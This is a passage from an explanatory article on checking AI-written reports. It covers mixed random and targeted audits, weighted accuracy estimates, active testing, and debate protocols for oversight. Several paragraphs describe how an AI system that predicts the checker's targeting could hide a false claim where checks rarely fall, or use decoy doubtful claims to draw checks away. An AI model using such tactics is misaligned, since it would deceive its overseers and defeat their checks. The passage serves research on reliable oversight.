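| The 5 most doubtful and 5 of the others at random | 53% | 5.3% |
| 10 claims at random | 10% | 10% |

When the signal works, the mixed policy's five targeted checks have a 50 per cent chance of including the false claim. If they miss it, the five random checks find it with probability 5/95, which adds 2.6 percentage points.

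The reason to mix targeted and random checks is that the checker usually doesn't know how often the signal is blind, and an AI system that can predict the signal may be able to change how often that happens. If the checker knew the figure, mixing would never be the best policy on average. Targeting every check finds more false claims if the signal is blind less than 90 per cent of the time, and checking at random finds more if the figure is higher.

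Suppose the false claim is always the one least likely to be checked. A policy with 10 checks gives each of the 100 claims some probability of being checked, and these probabilities add up to 10. At least one claim must therefore have a probability of 10 per cent or less, so no policy can guarantee more than a 10 per cent chance of checking the false claim. Checking at random guarantees 10 per cent because every claim is equally likely to be checked. Targeting every check guarantees nothing, because 90 of the claims have no chance of being checked.

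More generally, if the checker targets t of the n claims and picks r of the others at random, every claim has at least an

r / (n − t)

chance of being checked. A system that has learned the targeting rule perfectly still can't get below this floor, provided that it can't predict the random draw. The checker should therefore make the draw after the report is finished.

The minimum chance of catching a false claim is low for a single report but adds up over many. If every report contains one false claim that the signal can't detect, the mixed policy has a better than even chance of finding at least one within 13 reports. Checking only at random reaches that chance within seven reports, and targeting every check never finds one. When a random check turns up a false claim, the checker also learns that the signal missed something, which targeted checks alone could not reveal.

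True claims can also draw checks away from a false one. If a report includes 10 extra true claims that look more doubtful than everything else, they use up all 10 targeted checks. They affect random checks much less, because checking 10 of the 110 claims at random still finds the false one 9 per cent of the time.

### Estimating accuracy from uneven checks

A checker who looks for errors where they are most likely will find a higher share of false claims than the whole report contains. Suppose 20 of the report's 100 claims look doubtful and five of those are false, while two of the other 80 are also false. The true error rate is 7 per cent. If the checker gives each doubtful claim a 40 per cent chance of being checked and every other claim a 10 per cent chance, they will make 16 checks on average. They will find an average of 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.2 false claims, or about 14 per cent of the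 claims checked.

The checker can correct the estimate by counting each false claim it finds as 1/p false claims, where p is the probability that the claim was checked. A doubtful one then counts as 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 and any other as 1 / 0.1 = 10. On average the total is 2 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 7, the true number. This works for any probabilities above zero, because a false claim is found with probability p and counted as 1/p, so it adds 1 to the total on average. If the checker never looked at the confident claims, the estimate would average 5 and no weighting could recover the other two.

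The corrected estimate is right on average but can vary widely. If the checker decides independently whether to check each claim, the estimate's standard deviation in the example is 5.0 percentage points, compared with 6.1 if every claim has the same 16 per cent chance of being checked. But if the checker raises the chance to 60 per cent for doubtful claims and lowers it to 5 per cent for the others, the standard deviation is 6.4, which is worse than uniform sampling, because each confident error the checker finds counts as 20 false claims.

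*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) studies the general version of this problem, in which a model predicts every answer and checks of selected answers correct the overall estimate. The best probability of checking an item is proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. In the example, a doubtful claim is 10 times as likely to be false as another claim, so it should be checked only about 3.2 times as often. If the model badly underestimates its error on some items, the checker gives them tiny probabilities and the variance of the estimate can become very large.

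They solve this by mixing targeted and uniform sampling, choosing the mixture with the lowest estimated variance while allowing for mistakes in the error estimates. They prove that, with enough data and consistent error estimates, the mixture is at least as accurate as either method alone. In one test, they estimated a presidential candidate's approval from survey data, using a poorly trained model to decide whom to ask. Targeting people the model was uncertain about gave a less accurate estimate than uniform sampling, and the mixture was more accurate than either.

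The best mixture of uniform and targeted sampling can be mostly uniform. In a simulation from *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), the median weight on uniform sampling was 0.75 when the targeting used the model's uncertainty. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) also mixes in uniform sampling when earlier answers guide the next check, so that every item keeps a positive chance of selection.

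*Active testing* applies the same idea to measuring how well a model does on a test when correct answers are expensive. If the checker labels M of N questions one at a time, the loss on the m-th question gets a weight of

1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

where q is the probability with which the checker picked that question from those remaining. With uniform sampling, q is 1 / (N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. Questions that the checker was unlikely to pick get larger weights.

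*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) made this practical for language models. A second model, which can be much smaller than the tested one, is given a few labelled examples and predicts which questions the tested model will probably get wrong. The second model stays fixed as labels come in, so the method is closer to a fixed design than to adaptive sampling. In tests on Llama 2 models, it typically reduced the error of the estimate by 25 to 50 per cent compared with the same number of random labels.

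The method did badly in one case, when a 70-billion-parameter model helped to test itself on sentences from film reviews. The researchers examined the 45 sentences with the highest loss and found that 75 per cent had wrong labels. The problem disappeared when they removed a larger group of such sentences. The model was probably confident and right about many of them, so the checker rarely picked them, and each one it did pick counted heavily as an error.

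### Letting an opponent choose the check

Another way to find a confident error is to ask a second AI to point it out. In *debate*, a proposed method for supervising AI systems, one AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human judge decides which is right. The attacker gains by exposing errors, so it has a reason to look for false claims that seem settled.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that the judge may need to look at very little. The defender writes out every step of a calculation, and the opponent points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the position of that step, its result and its two inputs. If the calculation has s steps and each result is a single binary digit, the judge reads at most

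log2 s + 3

digits, or about 23 for a million steps. This assumes debaters with unlimited abilities and a judge who never makes a mistake. The researchers leave open whether debates between real language models need so few checks.

A real opponent may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime, but finding its factors may be practically impossible. A dishonest defender can split the possible factors into ten ranges and claim that each range contains none. At least one claim is false, but neither AI can tell which. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. The opponent is in the same position as the checker with 100 claims and a blind signal.

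*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by having the opponent give probabilities instead of choosing a claim. The opponent can say that each of the ten claims has a 10 per cent chance of being false. The defender must then choose a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. Since the defender doesn't know where the factor is either, it will probably pick a true claim, for which the opponent's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. The defender gains little because its reward depends on the size of that error.

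The paper proves that an honest defender can win if it can answer every sub-claim and the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims change the conclusion only slightly. It also proves that an opponent can limit a dishonest defender's average reward with computation comparable to the defender's, even if the argument is unstable. This guarantee is an average over many questions, so it doesn't cover each one. The opponent's computation also grows with a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per step. That factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims, so each step has to be split into only a few parts. An earlier version of the proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which the researchers corrected in 2026.

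*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proves a guarantee that holds for every question. The opponent picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure. Suppose a conclusion is true if most of 99 studies support it, and the defender says that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of the 66 sub-claims are false. A random check finds one of them with probability at least 17/66, or about 1/4. If the defender says that only 50 studies support it, a single false sub-claim could reverse the result, and a random check might find it only 2 per cent of the time. The opponent can reject such an argument as too sensitive, and the defender then loses.

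This requirement excludes arguments that could fail because of one false claim among many, which a random audit can easily miss. Any false conclusion must therefore rest on enough false claims, or on claims that the opponent checks often enough, for a random draw to find one. If an argument needs all n of its sub-claims to be true and only one is false, the opponent has only a 1/n chance of finding it, so such an argument qualifies only if n is small.

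If each sub-claim rests on further sub-claims, the opponent repeats the draw at each level. With a chance of at least 1/ρ per level, it catches a false conclusion after d levels with a probability of at least

1 / ρ^d

For ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1/64, so about 293 debates give a 99 per cent chance of catching it. Reading every claim at the lowest level would take 99³ (about 970,000) checks. The researchers also prove that no method that can learn about human judgements only by asking for them can need substantially fewer than ρ^d of them. All of this assumes that the human judges the last claim correctly.

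In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when the judge is sometimes wrong. The debaters in their model don't know the judge's standard and have to learn it from the verdicts. They prove that k wrong verdicts can cause on the order of d × k mistakes, where d is here the number of mistakes the best learner would make with a perfect judge. A learner who sees the right answers directly, apart from k wrong ones, can keep its mistakes to about k plus terms that grow more slowly. They also construct cases in which two opposing debaters never learn the standard, while two cooperating debaters learn it after a fixed number of mistakes.
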